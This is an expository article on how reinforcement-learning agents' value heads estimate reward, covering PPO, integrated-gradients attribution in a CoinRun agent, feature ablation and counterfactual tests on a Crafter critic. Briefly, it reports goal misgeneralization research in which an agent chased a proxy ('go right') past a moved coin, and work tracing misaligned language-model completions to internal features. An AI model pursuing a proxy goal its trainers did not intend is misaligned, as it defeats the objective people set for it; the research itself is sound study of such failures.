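# How reinforcement-learning agents value situations they have never met

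## Value functions, policies and novel states

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called an agent, learns by trial and error which actions bring it reward. An agent for a video game is usually a neural network that learns a policy and a value function together. The policy chooses an action based on the picture on the screen, and the value function estimates how much reward will follow from that point. The agent learns both from the situations it meets during training. In a situation that training never included, the network still outputs a value and picks an action. Researchers have examined the internals of such networks to learn where those outputs come from and whether one could have predicted them from the features the network already had.

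### Reward, return and value

At each time step the agent is in a state $s$, which in a video game is the situation on the screen. It takes an action $a$, such as a jump, then receives a reward $r$, which is a single number, and moves to the next state $s'$. An episode is one play of the game from start to finish. The policy $\pi(a \mid s)$ gives the probability of each action in each state.

The return from time $t$ is the sum of all rewards from then on, with later ones counting for less:

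$$G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \cdots$$

Here $\gamma$ is the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1. Murphy, in *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), gives two reasons for discounting. Discounting keeps the sum finite when play never ends, and it favours reaching rewards sooner. With a discount factor of 0.99, a reward of 1 is worth 0.86 at 15 steps and 0.84 at 17.

The value function is the expected return from a state, given the policy. A companion function, $Q$, also fixes the first action:

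$$V^{\pi}(s) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[G_t \mid s_t = s], \qquad Q^{\pi}(s,a) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[G_t \mid s_t = s,\, a_t = a]$$

Suppose the only reward in a game is a coin worth 1, and the agent is certain to reach it in 100 steps. With a discount factor of 0.999 per step, the value of the present state is $0.999^{100} \approx 0.905$. A discount factor of 0.99 would reduce that value to 0.366.

Now suppose there is a deadly saw beside the agent, and the policy runs for the coin with probability 0.98 and into the saw with probability 0.02. $Q$ is 0.905 for running to the coin and 0 for running into the saw. $V$ is the average of the two, weighted by the policy, or 0.887. The state is worth less than before, even though the coin has not moved, because the policy sometimes runs into the saw. Values always depend on the policy being followed. The difference $Q(s,a) - V(s)$ is the advantage of an action,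 which is about +0.018 for running to the coin and −0.887 for running into the saw.

### How training shapes the value head and the policy

An agent can't look up the true value function of a complicated game, so it learns an estimate. The part of the network that outputs this estimate is the value head, or critic, and the part that outputs action probabilities is the actor. Methods that train the two together are called actor-critic methods.

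Training the value head rests on a simple consistency. The value of a state should equal the reward on the next step plus the discounted value of the state that follows. After each step, then, there is a better-informed estimate to compare with the old one:

$$\text{target} = r_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1}), \qquad \delta_t = r_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)$$

The first quantity is the temporal-difference target and $\delta_t$ is the temporal-difference error. If the head outputs 0.80 for one frame and 0.86 for the next, with no reward in between, the target is 0.999 × 0.86, or 0.859, and the error is +0.059. Training then adjusts the network's weights slightly to reduce the square of that error. When the episode ends, there is no later state, so the target is just the reward.

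In this way, value estimates spread backwards from a reward. Murphy traces this in a corridor of three cells with a discount of 0.9, using a method related to the one that learns $Q$. After the first episode, the estimate for stepping towards the reward is 1 in the last cell. After the second, it is 0.9 in the cell before, and after the third, it is 0.81 in the cell before that. A table can store each of these numbers separately, but a neural network uses the same weights for every state, so correcting the estimate for one frame also shifts the estimates for others, including frames the agent has never seen. Murphy also warns that the targets themselves come from the estimate being trained, and that the procedure can diverge with neural networks.

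Most of the game-playing agents in this line of research learned by proximal policy optimization, or PPO, which Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017) introduced in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*. PPO alternates between playing and learning. The current policy plays for a fixed number of steps, and the value head's estimates along the way yield an estimated advantage for every action taken:

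$$\hat{A}_t = \delta_t + (\gamma\lambda)\,\delta_{t+1} + (\gamma\lambda)^2\,\delta_{t+2} + \cdots$$

The setting $\lambda$ controls how many future steps affect the advantage estimate. With the common values $\gamma = 0.999$ and $\lambda = 0.95$, a prediction error 20 steps later still gets about a third of its full weight. Training then makes actions with a positive advantage more probable and actions with a negative advantage less probable.

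PPO's own contribution is a brake on this step. Let $\rho_t$ be the new probability of the action divided by the old one. The policy maximises

$$\min\big(\rho_t \hat{A}_t,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho_t,\, 1-\epsilon,\, 1+\epsilon)\,\hat{A}_t\big)$$

averaged over the recorded steps. With $\epsilon = 0.2$, an action that had probability 0.50 and turned out well gains nothing from going above 0.60 in that round. On seven simulated robot tasks, with 0 for a random policy and 1 for the best result, Schulman and colleagues measured an average score of 0.82 with the clip and −0.39 without any brake. The value head trains on the same recorded play, by squared error. Where both share a network, a single objective adds the policy term, subtracts the value error, and adds a small bonus for keeping the policy's choices varied.

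The critic's influence on the policy is therefore real but indirect. It also has a limit, which *Boundary Control of a Modified Timoshenko-Ehrenfest Beam via Reduced-Order Reinforcement Learning* (2026) sets out as a lemma. For any function $b$ of the state alone,

$$\mathbb{E}_{a \sim \pi}\big[\nabla \log \pi(a \mid s)\, b(s)\big] = 0$$

Subtracting $V(s)$ from the return does not change the average direction of the plain policy update, and a good estimate makes the update less noisy. The policy can therefore learn the right action in a state even if the value head is wrong about that state. PPO is only partly protected from such errors, because its advantage estimates also contain the values of later states, and errors in those values do affect the update.

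Once training stops, the value estimates no longer affect what the agent does. It acts by sampling from the policy's probabilities, which doesn't involve the value output, so deleting the value head from a finished PPO agent would not change how it plays. Programs that search ahead through possible moves, as strong Go and chess programs do, still use the values in their search.

### Inside the network

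An agent that learns from images usually has one trunk of shared layers and two heads, one that estimates value and one that chooses actions. *Understanding RL Vision* (Hilton, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) describes such an agent trained on CoinRun, a platform game in which it must get past saws, enemies and chasms to reach a coin at the end of the level. The agent's network passes a 64-by-64-pixel image through five convolutional layers and then two fully connected layers of 256 and 512 units. The last layer has ten units, one for the value and nine for the actions.

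*How does an agent with multiple goals choose a target* adopts the five-convolution design for an agent that collects keys and opens locks. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) also put actor and critic on one convolutional network in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, where their CoinRun agent ran past the coin after they had moved it. Schulman and colleagues used separate networks for their robot tasks, as does the 2026 work on the elastic beam, where actor and critic each have two layers of 64 units. For images, though, *Rethinking Value Function Learning for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes sharing as the usual practice. Features that one head learns to detect can help the other, but the two objectives may push the shared weights in different directions.

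A convolutional layer slides a small set of weights across the picture and computes a number at each position for how strongly the patch there matches the weights. These numbers are called activations, and the grid of activations from one set of weights is called a channel. The first convolutional layer in Hilton and colleagues' network has 16 channels, and the other four have 32 each. Because a channel applies the same weights everywhere, it may respond to a saw at the left of the screen much as it does to one at the right. A feature is a property of the input that the network detects this way, such as the presence of a saw. Channels and features do not always match one to one, since a channel can respond to unrelated things and a feature can spread over several channels.

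The last layer does only simple arithmetic. If $h(s)$ stands for the 512 activations just before it, then

$$V(s) = w \cdot h(s) + b$$

where training has fixed the weights $w$ and the constant $b$. The action units take their own weighted sums of the same 512 numbers, which the network then converts into probabilities. Both heads draw on the same features, and each can weigh them differently. The formula also holds for a frame unlike any in training, so forecasting the value of a novel state comes down to forecasting what $h$ does there. That is the hard part, since several layers of nonlinear processing stand between the picture and $h$.

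Researchers often use linear probes to find out what information a network's activations contain. They record the activations on many frames, note a quantity for each frame, such as the distance to the coin, and fit a weighted sum of the activations that predicts it. If the weighted sum also works on frames left out of the fitting, the activations contain that information in a form that a single layer could extract. The probe doesn't show whether the network uses the information. To test that, researchers have to change the activations and see whether the output changes.

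### Procgen

Much of this work uses games from Procgen, a set of 16 that Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues (2019) presented in *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning*. The levels are procedurally generated, meaning that a program creates each one at random within the rules of the game. In CoinRun, the program varies the platforms, crates and obstacles. In Maze, a mouse looks for cheese in mazes from 3 by 3 to 25 by 25 cells. In Heist, a gem lies behind locks of up to three colours, and the keys are scattered around the level.

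All this variety is meant to make memorising useless. Cobbe and colleagues trained agents on sets of 100 to 100,000 levels and tested them on levels they had not seen. In almost every game, agents with small training sets did much better on their training levels than on new ones, and closing the gap took as many as 10,000 training levels. In another experiment, the training levels always came in the same order. The agents became competent at the first several, but a test with the order shuffled showed that they had learned almost nothing about the game's levels in general.

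However, even a large training set lacks any variation that its level generator never produces, and held-out test levels from the same generator lack it too. In CoinRun, the coin is always at the far right of the level, so an agent could play 100,000 levels without meeting one in which "go to the coin" and "go to the right" require different actions.

### What "valuing" can mean

To say that such an agent values the coin may mean any of three things, and the evidence for each is different.

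Saying that an agent values a coin may mean that its value head gives a higher output when the coin is in view. One can check this on a still image without letting the agent act. The result describes a prediction of reward, which the trained agent does not use to choose actions.

It may instead be a statement about the policy's internal workings, namely that some activations represent the coin or its position as the place to go. PPO does not build in such a representation, so researchers have to check whether a given policy has one. The persuasive test is to alter the candidate activations and see whether the agent heads somewhere else.

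Or it may concern behaviour only: offered a choice, the agent goes for the coin. Langosco and colleagues call the reward that an agent appears to pursue its behavioral objective, and they give a formula for inferring it. Let $\tau$ be the agent's observed path and $R$ a candidate reward function. Then

$$p(R \mid \tau) \propto p(\tau \mid R)\, p(R)$$

A candidate reward function is more credible if it was plausible to begin with and if an agent pursuing it would probably have taken the observed path. This calculation was done in a small grid world, and it soon becomes intractable in larger ones. Several reward functions may also fit the same path equally well, so the choice of test situation matters.

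### What can be new about a state

A state can lie outside an agent's experience in several ways:

- Familiar objects stand in a new arrangement, as in a fresh CoinRun level with the usual saws and platforms in other places.
- Features that always occurred together now occur apart, as when the coin lies in the middle of the level and the wall at the right end has no coin beside it.
- An object or property appears that training never contained, such as a red gem in front of an agent that has only ever seen yellow lines.

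Procedural generation gives an agent plenty of practice with new arrangements. But if the generator always produces two features together, the training rewards don't determine which one the agent should value. The network also has no learned feature specific to an entirely new object, so its response depends on which existing features the object activates.

Some experiments combine familiar features in new ways and also introduce features the agent has never seen. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then gave it a choice between a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. The yellow colour and the line shape, which had always appeared together in training, were now on different objects. The gem's shape and the line's red colour were also new to the agent.

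## How a CoinRun agent's value head computes its estimate

*Understanding RL Vision* is the founding study of what happens inside a value head. Hilton and colleagues trained a CoinRun agent until it almost never failed, then analyzed its value estimates frame by frame. They identified which on-screen objects raised or lowered the estimate, and checked part of their account by editing the network's weights and counting the agent's deaths by cause. Other researchers have since used related tools on Atari games and language models.

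### What the number means

The hazards in CoinRun are stationary buzzsaws, moving enemies and lava at the bottom of chasms. Boxes are harmless, and the agent's character can run past them or land on them. Hilton and colleagues used the original version, which differs slightly from the one in Procgen. The original shows the character's horizontal and vertical speed through the shades of grey of two small squares in the top left corner of the picture. The network has no memory and computes each value from a single frame, so without the squares it could not distinguish a rising character from a falling one.

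The only reward is a fixed bonus for reaching the coin. Count that bonus as 1 and let $T$ be the number of steps the agent takes to get there. Then

$$V(s) = \mathbb{E}\big[\gamma^{T}\,\mathbf{1}\{\text{the agent reaches the coin}\}\big], \qquad \gamma = 0.999$$

where $\mathbf{1}$ stands for 1 on success and 0 on failure. With $\gamma$ at exactly 1, this would be the plain probability of finishing the level. At 0.999 it is that probability with a small deduction for time, and Hilton and colleagues accordingly report values as percentages. (Langosco and colleagues paid 10 for the coin, so one has to divide their agents' values by 10 to read them this way.)

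A value of 95% is still ambiguous, because distance and danger both lower the estimate. The agent could be certain to reach the coin in 51 steps, or it could have a 98% chance of reaching a coin 31 steps away.

The team also designed the network to be easy to interpret. They started with a larger standard architecture called IMPALA, cut its convolutional layers from twelve to five, and removed the shortcuts that let information skip a layer. The detectors for whole objects were then together in the third convolutional layer, whereas with twelve layers they had been spread out and mixed with features that were harder to interpret. Nearly all the findings below concern the smaller network's third layer. Agents that weren't designed to be interpretable are probably harder to understand.

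### Dividing a value among activations

Let $A(x)$ be the third layer's activations for a frame $x$, and let $F$ be the rest of the network's computation, so that $V(x) = F(A(x))$. Attribution aims to divide $V(x)$ among the entries of $A(x)$.

If $F$ were a weighted sum of activations, each activation's contribution would be unambiguous, since it would equal the activation times its weight. This is the case in the last hidden layer of a network. In *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability in Reinforcement Learning Models*, DuPlessie trained a sparse autoencoder on the last hidden layer of a small network that plays Ms. Pacman by estimating $Q$ for each joystick direction. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to rewrite activations as a sum of a few features from a long list. In the last hidden layer, each feature's effect on the output is a constant times the feature's activation.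 One feature, active on about 1% of frames, responded when the player was travelling left along the bottom of the screen. It favoured continuing left or turning up, and counted against turning back.

In the CoinRun network, two more convolutional layers and several other nonlinear steps lie between the third layer and the value. Multiplying each activation by the gradient of $F$ at the actual activations fails to assign credit correctly when the output has levelled off, because the gradient measures only the output's sensitivity to small changes. Suppose $F(a_1, a_2) = \min(a_1 + a_2,\, 1)$ and both activations are 1. The output is 1, but a small change to either activation doesn't affect it, so the gradient is zero and neither activation gets any credit.

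Integrated gradients, the method that Hilton and colleagues chose, avoids this by adding up the gradient along the way from zero. Scale all the activations by a number $\alpha$ and raise $\alpha$ from 0 to 1. By the chain rule,

$$\frac{d}{d\alpha} F(\alpha A(x)) = \sum_i A_i(x)\, \frac{\partial F}{\partial a_i}(\alpha A(x))$$

Integrating both sides from 0 to 1 gives

$$F(A(x)) - F(0) = \sum_i A_i(x) \int_0^1 \frac{\partial F}{\partial a_i}(\alpha A(x))\, d\alpha$$

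Each term on the right belongs to one activation, and that term is its attribution. Written for the whole layer at once, with $\odot$ for multiplication entry by entry, the attribution is

$$\left(\int_0^1 \nabla_a F(\alpha A(x))\, d\alpha\right) \odot A(x)$$

and its components sum to $V(x) - F(0)$. In the toy example, each gradient is 1 until $\alpha$ reaches 0.5 and 0 afterwards, so each activation gets 0.5 and together they account for the whole output. For the real network, Hilton and colleagues approximated the integral with ten values of $\alpha$, from 0.1 to 1.

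The baseline $F(0)$ is the value the network outputs when every activation in the layer is zero. It is of the same order as the agent's average value, so a positive attribution is "good news", roughly a reason for this frame to be worth more than usual, and a negative one is "bad news".

The integral uses gradients taken at scaled-down activations, such as a layer at 30% of its normal strength. Perhaps no real frame produces such activations, so some of these gradients may describe behavior that never occurs in practice. Any path from zero to $A(x)$ gives the right total, but different paths divide it differently. An advantage of the straight path is that a direction in which $A(x)$ has no component gets no credit, whichever axes one uses to describe the layer. Shares that add up correctly still don't prove causation, which has to be tested by changing the network or the picture.

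### From 32 channels to a few objects

Attribution yields a number for every channel at every position in the frame, which is too much to look at. To reduce it, Hilton and colleagues used non-negative matrix factorisation. They sampled a few thousand frames from the agent's play and arranged the numbers in a table $M$, with a row for each position in each frame and a column for each of the 32 channels. The method then looks for two smaller tables with no negative entries such that

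$$M \approx W H$$

Each row of $H$ is a combination of channels in fixed proportions, and $W$ gives the amount of each combination at each position. Using four combinations reduces the 32 numbers at each position to four. The method doesn't allow negative values, but attributions can be negative, so the team first put the positive and negative parts into separate rows.

Factorising the activations into 16 combinations of channels produced a detailed inventory of the game's scenery, including left and right ends of platforms, corners of boxes, and short and long walls, along with coins and buzzsaws. Factorising the attributions into four combinations gave a shorter list that was closer to what matters for the value: buzzsaws, coins, enemies moving left, and a mixture of the agent itself and enemies moving right. A channel may respond strongly to something that doesn't affect the output, and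 attribution gives such a channel little weight.

Selecting by attribution has since worked in much larger networks. Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025), in *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, looked for the internal features behind bad behaviour in language models, one of which had learned from inaccurate health information. They used a cheaper formula than the integral, with a single gradient and the average activation as the baseline:

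$$\delta_i = -(g \cdot d_i)\,\big((a - \bar a) \cdot d_i\big)$$

Here $d_i$ is the direction of feature $i$, $a$ is the activation, $\bar a$ is its average, and $g$ is the gradient of the model's loss on the text it produced. They compared the 100 features that ranked highest on this measure with the 100 whose activations differed most between the misbehaving model and a well-behaved one. They then strengthened or suppressed each feature and graded the resulting text. More of the features chosen by attribution changed the behaviour, and the average change was larger. Their formula has the weakness shown in the toy example above, and they recommend integrated gradients where the output has levelled off.

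Hilton and colleagues labeled each CoinRun feature by looking at the patches of screen that activated it most, so the labels describe only the strongest responses. Every top example for one feature contained a buzzsaw, but during play the feature often responded to platforms without one. The coin feature also responded strongly to the speed square in the top left when the square was white, which meant that the character was running right at full speed. These two uses did not conflict in training because the speed squares never move and coins never appeared in the left half of the frame.

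Most recipes were close to a single channel, which suggests that the channels were already reasonable units of description. Similarly, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) report in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that individual neurons in language models gave as sparse a description as the features of sparse autoencoders. Having more features also doesn't guarantee a richer account. DuPlessie's autoencoder had 2,048 features for 512 activations, but about 80% of the features never became active in 1,000 games.

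Where the channels are poor units, a method that starts from them will struggle. Hilton proposed an alternative in 2024 that does not depend on the choice of axes, and Lintunen and Machado (2026), in *Mastering Atari 2600 Games with Discovered Options*, applied it to an Atari agent. The method looks for directions in which the input varies a lot and to which the output is also sensitive. It combines two tables of averages,

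$$\Sigma = \mathbb{E}\big[(x-\mu)(x-\mu)^\top\big], \qquad \Gamma = \mathbb{E}\big[\nabla u(x)\, \nabla u(x)^\top\big]$$

where $x$ is the picture, $\mu$ the average picture and $u$ the output under study. In their case, $u$ was not a value but a learned signal that changes slowly during play and that the agent uses to practise skills. In Freeway, a game about crossing a road, the signal turned out to follow the two slowest cars, over which the agent has no control. After Lintunen and Machado added a training objective based on predicting the agent's own actions, it followed the agent's position on the road.

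The CoinRun network based its value estimates on surprisingly few combinations of position and feature. In one example frame, ten of these combinations accounted for more than 80% of the total attribution, ignoring whether each amount was positive or negative. Coins usually raised the estimate and enemies usually lowered it, but there were exceptions, such as a buzzsaw feature with positive attribution at one position and negative attribution right next to it. Hilton and colleagues' best guess is that training can split credit almost arbitrarily between things that always appear together, as coins and end walls do.

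### Misdetections

To find mistakes in the value head, Hilton and colleagues calculated the advantage estimate $\hat{A}_t$ for each step of play and looked for unusually high or low results. These occur when something unexpected happens or when the value estimate is wrong. The team found two clear errors, which they call hallucinations.

In one case, the value rose from 95% to 98% for a single frame. Attribution traced the rise to a curved yellow-brown shape in the background that happened to be next to a wall and activated the coin feature. In the other case, the value dropped from 94% to 85% for one frame. The character, which was grey-blue and crouching against a mottled background, had activated the buzzsaw feature. The frame also contained a real buzzsaw, but most of the effect came from the character.

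Neither error lasted long enough to affect play. Both are still informative about unfamiliar states, because the value changed in response to a coin or an extra buzzsaw that wasn't there. The change depended on whether the pixels matched a detector. Both examples came from a deliberate search, so they don't show how often this happens.

The network can also lack information it needs. In one of the few levels the agent failed, a moving enemy hid a buzzsaw while the character was in mid-air. The character drifted too far right, and the buzzsaw reappeared too late to avoid. The network has no memory, so it could not account for the hidden buzzsaw when estimating value or choosing an action.

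Attribution became less reliable in unusual frames, which are the ones most worth explaining. In the frame with the false buzzsaw, most features had large positive and negative attributions at once, and a significant part of the total lay outside the recipes. Hilton and colleagues had no good explanation for this. They suggest that the recipes fit ordinary frames best because the factorisation weighted every frame equally and unusual frames are rare.

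Attribution also works in hindsight, on a value that the network has already produced. Predicting values from a list of features is a separate test, and *Understanding RL Vision* does not include one. *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (2021) does this for a chess program. Its method is to describe each position by a few human concepts $c$ and fit the formula

$$\hat v = \tanh(w \cdot c + b)$$

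to the output of the program's value head, using 100,000 positions for fitting and 30,000 others for testing. When the only concepts were differences in the number of pawns, knights, bishops, rooks and queens, the fitted weights settled near the piece values that beginners learn, after 128,000 steps of the program's training. With broader concepts, material began to count at 16,000 steps, and king safety, threats and mobility from 32,000. A formula like this can be used on a new position without consulting the network. But it describes a correlation, and the same work warns, about reading concepts from activations, that a network may contain something that merely goes along with the human concept.

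### Removing a feature from the network

To test whether the features they had found did any work, Hilton and colleagues deleted two of them, one at a time. Let $v$ be the recipe for a feature, written as a list of 32 channel weights. The matrix

$$P = I - \frac{v v^\top}{\lVert v \rVert^2}$$

removes from any set of activations the part that lies along $v$ and leaves the rest alone. The team multiplied the weights of the next layer by $P$, so that later layers could no longer receive that feature. Because the recipes were close to single channels, this was nearly the same as disconnecting one channel. They then ran each version of the agent on 10,000 levels and recorded what killed it.

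| Version | Buzzsaw | Enemy moving left | Enemy moving right | Several or other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original agent | 0.37% | 0.16% | 0.12% | 0.08% |
| Buzzsaw feature removed | 12.76% | 0.16% | 0.08% | 0.05% |
| Left-moving enemy feature removed | 0.36% | 4.69% | 0.97% | 0.07% |
| Original agent, buzzsaws invisible | 32.20% | 0.05% | 0.05% | 0.05% |

After its buzzsaw feature was removed, the agent died on buzzsaws about 34 times as often but handled enemies as well as before. Removing the feature for left-moving enemies also increased deaths from right-moving ones, which makes sense because enemies change direction.

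This is much stronger evidence than a coloured overlay on a screenshot, but it is evidence about the policy. Hilton and colleagues found the features by looking for what influenced the value estimate, then measured deaths, which depend on the agent's actions. The policy and value heads share the third layer, and the result shows that the policy relies on a feature that also matters to the value estimate. Hilton and colleagues did not report how the edits changed the value estimates.

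The last row of the table shows how much the analysis missed. With buzzsaws invisible, the original agent died on them in 32.20% of levels. Removing the feature produced only about 39% of the increase in deaths caused by making buzzsaws invisible. The team repeated the procedure to remove more, but could not get past roughly 50% without damaging the agent's other abilities. The network evidently has other ways of detecting buzzsaws that the factorisation did not isolate. A value forecast based only on the readable features would omit those detectors, and an unfamiliar object might activate one of them.

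### Why the features were readable

Hilton and colleagues found many features they could name only in the third layer. Earlier layers seemed to consist mostly of memorised colour combinations, and later layers contained mixtures of objects that were hard to interpret. The team noticed that this matched how the game generates its levels. CoinRun rearranges objects in every level, but it draws them from a handful of visual patterns and always follows the same few rules.

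They turned this observation into the diversity hypothesis, which holds that interpretable features tend to form at a given level of abstraction if, and only if, training is varied enough at that level. Their reasoning for "only if" is that without variety, a network can do well by memorising, so it need not learn features that would also work elsewhere. They are less sure of the "if" part, because a feature also has to be useful for the task.

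As a test, they trained agents on fixed sets of 100 to 100,000 levels, with two agents for each set size. Two researchers, who weren't told how many levels each agent had trained on, then judged whether each of eight features per agent consistently responded to the same kind of object and whether its effect on the value made sense. The averages below come from the published scores.

| Training levels | New levels completed | Features judged interpretable | Range of the four scores |
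|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63% | 20% | 4–53% |
| 300 | 67% | 13% | 6–23% |
| 1,000 | 74% | 14% | 10–21% |
| 3,000 | 90% | 35% | 24–45% |
| 10,000 | 97% | 68% | 54–90% |
| 30,000 | 99% | 85% | 75–90% |
| 100,000 | 99% | 84% | 70–96% |

All the agents completed more than 99% of their training levels, so the differences between them appear only on new ones. In the agent trained on 100 levels that Hilton and colleagues displayed, the value rose smoothly as the level went on, apparently because the network had memorised how many steps were left. Its value estimates would have looked excellent on any training level, but the features behind them responded to irrelevant objects in the background.

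The interpretability scores aren't very reliable. For one agent trained on 100 levels, one researcher judged 52.5% of the features interpretable and the other 8.75%. The researchers could sometimes guess the size of the training set from how smooth the value graph was, and they stopped scoring once they thought the trend was clear. Hilton and colleagues call the results illustrative and the hypothesis "highly unproven". The experiment varied only the number of training levels, so it can't separate the effect of variety on interpretability from its effect on generalisation, which rose at the same time.

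Even so, the table is a reason for caution about interpretability studies that use very few levels. In *Interpretable Learning Dynamics in Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning*, Pandev (2025) compared heat maps of what influenced five kinds of CoinRun agent and concluded that agents with a built-in reward for curiosity develop broader, more structured attention. Each agent trained on 10 levels for a million steps, while Hilton and colleagues' main agent trained for about two billion. With so few levels, a network can rely on memorised backgrounds, and Pandev did not test the maps by changing the networks.

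The hypothesis implies that how well we can predict an agent's valuation of an unfamiliar state depends on what makes the state unfamiliar. Features that respond to a buzzsaw wherever it stands appeared only in agents that had seen buzzsaws in many different positions during training. Those features give some basis for predicting how an agent will value a new arrangement of the same objects, but they help much less when an object looks different. Hilton and colleagues tried to generate images from scratch that would strongly activate particular features, and beyond the first layer they got only clouds of colour. Retraining the agent with randomly generated artwork did not help. They concluded that CoinRun is so visually simple that an agent can identify each object from a small configuration of pixels, and that features which detect objects this way behave unpredictably on images from outside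 the game.

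## Testing a value head by changing one thing in the state

Attribution divides up a value that the network has already produced. In a counterfactual intervention, one changes only a single element of the state and runs the network again to see how the value changes. Naderi, Akherati and Chen (2026) applied this method to thousands of states from a survival game called Crafter in *Visualizing the World Model in an Agent's Value Function*, the most systematic test of this kind on a value head.

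### Why heat maps need a test

Much of the earlier work on game-playing agents relied on saliency maps, which highlight the parts of the picture that most affect the network's output. In *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019) collected 46 claims about agents from 11 papers that used such maps as evidence. Only three of the claims had any further experimental support.

They then checked three plausible readings of saliency maps by changing the game. In Breakout, where the player knocks out bricks with a ball, the map lit up around a gap in the wall, as if the agent had learned to aim there. But when the team moved the bricks sideways, the highlighting did not reliably follow the gap. In Amidar, a maze game similar to Pac-Man, the map often highlighted the score display as brightly as the player's character. The team replaced the score with zeros, random numbers, a fixed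 number or a falling count. The agent's total reward changed by different amounts, while the maps stayed almost the same. Enemies also seemed to light up more when they were near the player, but the team measured almost no relation between brightness and distance.

Atrey and colleagues concluded that saliency maps are useful for suggesting hypotheses but poor for confirming them. They also warned about "fat-hand" interventions, which change more than the experimenter intended. The Crafter experiments have this problem too.

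### The game and the agent

*Benchmarking the Spectrum of Agent Capabilities* (Hafner, 2021) introduced Crafter, a simplified, two-dimensional game similar to Minecraft. Every episode takes place in a new random world of grassland, forest, lakes and mountains. The player sees an area 9 squares wide and 7 high, and has to eat, drink, sleep and fight off monsters while gathering materials for tools.

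There are 22 achievements, each worth a reward of 1 the first time it happens in an episode. Many depend on earlier ones. Mining a diamond requires an iron pickaxe, which is made from iron. Mining iron requires a stone pickaxe, and mining stone requires a wooden one. The player also loses 0.1 for each health point lost and gains 0.1 for each one recovered, with health capped at nine points. There is no separate penalty for dying.

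Naderi and colleagues used Craftax-Classic, which Matthews, Beukman and colleagues introduced in *Craftax* (2024) as a much faster version of the game. Their agent received a list of 1,345 numbers instead of a picture. *Overcoming Valid Action Suppression in Unmasked Policy Gradient Algorithms* (2026) itemises them: 1,323 for the visible squares, 12 for the inventory, one each for health, food, drink and energy, and six for the direction the player faces, the light level and whether the player is asleep. A researcher can therefore remove a pickaxe by changing one number. The list contains no record of past achievements, and the agent has no memory.

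The team trained the agent with PPO for 100 billion steps and studied a checkpoint saved at 10 billion steps. At that point, according to their table of success rates, the agent completed about 20 of the 22 achievements per episode. The two hard ones were collecting a diamond and eating a ripe plant. The team froze the network and recorded 10,000 new episodes, with a median length of 632 steps. The agent collected a diamond in 35.0% of them.

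### The expected-ordering test

The test compares the critic's outputs with a ranking that people have worked out from the rules of the game:

1. Choose a set of recorded states, such as those in which the agent is about to mine a diamond.
2. Make several variants of each state by changing only the elements of interest.
3. Write down how the values of the variants should rank.
4. Run the frozen critic on every variant, and count a success if its outputs follow that ranking.

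For $N$ states with $m$ variants each, the success rate is

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{s} \mathbf{1}\big\{\hat V(s_1) < \hat V(s_2) < \cdots < \hat V(s_m)\big\}$$

In practice, most of the tests required only that one particular variant come out on top.

A critic that output independent random numbers would, by chance, rank the right variant first in 25% of states when there are four variants and in 50% when there are two. The water and food tests, explained below, compare four differences, and the right one must be both the largest and positive. It has a 1/4 chance of being the largest, and the largest of four random differences is positive unless all four are negative, so the chance of passing is 1/4 × 15/16, or 23.4%.

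| Test | States | Ranking required | Critic | Random numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diamond | 3,483 | Diamond with iron pickaxe above the three other combinations | 95.61% | 25% |
| Iron | 6,567 | Iron with stone pickaxe above the three other combinations | 87.67% | 25% |
| Plant | 1,883 | Ripe plant above unripe plant | 99.31% | 50% |
| Water | 9,473 | Visible water adds most when health and drink are both low | 82.25% | 23.4% |
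| Food | 9,692 | A visible cow adds most when health and food are both low | 83.24% | 23.4% |
| Inventory swap | 10,000 pairs | Late inventory below early inventory, in both early and late surroundings | 89.06% | 25% |

The 95% confidence intervals extend less than one percentage point either side of these scores. They account for chance variation in which episodes the team recorded, but not for differences between trained networks, because every score comes from one training run with one random seed.

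### Diamonds, iron and plants

For the diamond test, Naderi and colleagues took the state just before the agent first mined a diamond in each successful episode. The agent was facing the diamond with an iron pickaxe in its inventory. They made four variants of each state, with and without the pickaxe and with and without the diamond. In the variants without a diamond, they replaced every visible diamond with stone. They left out 21 states in which the agent was carrying enough material to make another pickaxe.

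Random numbers are a low bar for a trained critic, so it helps to ask which simple rules would pass. A critic that responded only to diamonds would fail, since its output would be the same with and without the pickaxe. However, a critic that added one fixed bonus for a diamond and another for a pickaxe would pass every time, even though it ignored the connection between them. A stricter test would measure the interaction

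$$I = \hat V(\text{both}) - \hat V(\text{diamond only}) - \hat V(\text{pickaxe only}) + \hat V(\text{neither})$$

which is positive only if the pickaxe adds more when there is a diamond to mine. The fixed-bonus explanation is unlikely here, because extra items in the inventory generally lowered this critic's estimates. The critic therefore probably does respond to the combination, but the 95.61% doesn't establish this without that other evidence.

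The iron test used the same design with a stone pickaxe. This time the team had to exclude 3,281 states, a third of the total, in which the agent could have made another pickaxe.

One reported exception is that when stone is in view, the critic usually gives a lower value if the agent has a wooden pickaxe than if it doesn't, even though the agent needs the pickaxe to collect the stone. The critic would fail the same kind of ranking test here, yet the agent collects stone in every episode.

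A rough calculation suggests that the ranking is wrong and that some of the critic's "failures" could be accurate valuations. With the right pickaxe in hand, a reward of 1 is one action away. Without it, the observation implies that two rewards are still to come, one for making the pickaxe and one for using it. If both arrive about $T$ steps from now, together they are worth $2 \times 0.99^{T}$, which is more than 1 whenever $T$ is below 69. A wooden pickaxe needs only wood and a table, so an agent without one may well have better prospects than an agent with one. An iron pickaxe usually takes much longer to replace. The stone pickaxe falls in between, which may partly explain why iron scored lower than diamond.

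The interventions here are fat-handed, meaning they change more than the one thing they target. Removing a pickaxe takes away the means to mine something, but it also makes the state look like one in which the reward for crafting that pickaxe is still available. Naderi and colleagues acknowledge that replacing a diamond with stone isn't neutral either, because the agent can mine the stone.

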